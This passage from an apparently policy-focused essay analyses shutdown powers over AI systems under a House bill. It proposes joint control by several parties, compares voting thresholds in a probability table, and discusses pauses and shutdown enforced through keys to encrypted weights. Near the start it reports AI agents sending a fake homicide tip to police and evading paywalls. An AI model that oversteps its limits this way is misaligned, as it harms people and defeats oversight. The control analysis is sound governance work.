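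The loose definition of an incident makes abuse easier. Anthropic reported in October that an AI agent had sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and that its models had evaded paywalls, according to FOX 13 Seattle. These incidents happened during internal testing, so the bill would probably exempt them. If an agent evaded a paywall while working for a customer, the secretary could call that an unintended goal, which would make an order possible. A total shutdown would be disproportionate, but the secretary would also make the first decision about proportionality.

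Abuse can also harm people in other countries, who have no vote on who holds the power. Mondaq notes that the June order cut off British users without warning, and argues that the United Kingdom has a serious national security problem because a foreign government can do this with a letter.

### Joint control

Under joint control, no party can act alone. The company, the compute provider and a government agency might each have one vote, with a shutdown requiring two. Under the House bill, the secretary has to consult the other officials but can act over their objections, so control isn't joint.

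The effect of joint control depends on whether the parties must agree to run the system or to shut it down. If a model can run only while all three parties consent, any of them can stop it by withdrawing consent, which protects against a company that ignores a danger. If all three must instead agree to a shutdown, any of them can keep the model running, so a government cannot stop it alone by falsely claiming that it is dangerous.

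When $n$ parties vote and a shutdown needs $k$ of them, the chance that it goes ahead is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

where $p$ is each party's chance of approving it, independently of the others. Suppose each party has a 5% chance of approving an unjustified shutdown, and a 10% chance of refusing a necessary one or failing to answer in time.

| Approval needed | Unjustified shutdown goes ahead | Necessary shutdown fails |
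|---|---|---|
| One party, which is the only holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why requiring everyone to agree is dangerous. Unanimity nearly eliminates abuse, but more than a quarter of the necessary shutdowns fail. Requiring two votes out of three results in less abuse and fewer failed shutdowns than giving the decision to a single holder. The advantage shrinks if the parties aren't independent, for example because the provider depends on the company's payments or both companies fear the same agency. If all three rely on the same mistaken report, the extra votes add little.

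Voting also takes time, even when everyone agrees. One solution is to let any party order a pause that ends after 24 hours unless a second party confirms it. A government could then stop an attack at once but couldn't close a company by itself. It might order a new pause every day, so the rule would have to bar a party from repeating one without new evidence. A day's pause can still do damage if the model helps run a hospital or a power grid, so the parties would need to arrange a backup beforehand.

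The parties could enforce such a rule through the keys to the encrypted weights. A key server would let the model load only while enough parties approved. If approval lapsed, software on the cluster would also have to end running jobs, because those machines would already have the weights in memory. The company's own engineers would probably build and maintain that software, so the other parties would need to inspect it and test the shutdown regularly. Otherwise they might not discover that the shutdown didn't work until they tried to stop the model.
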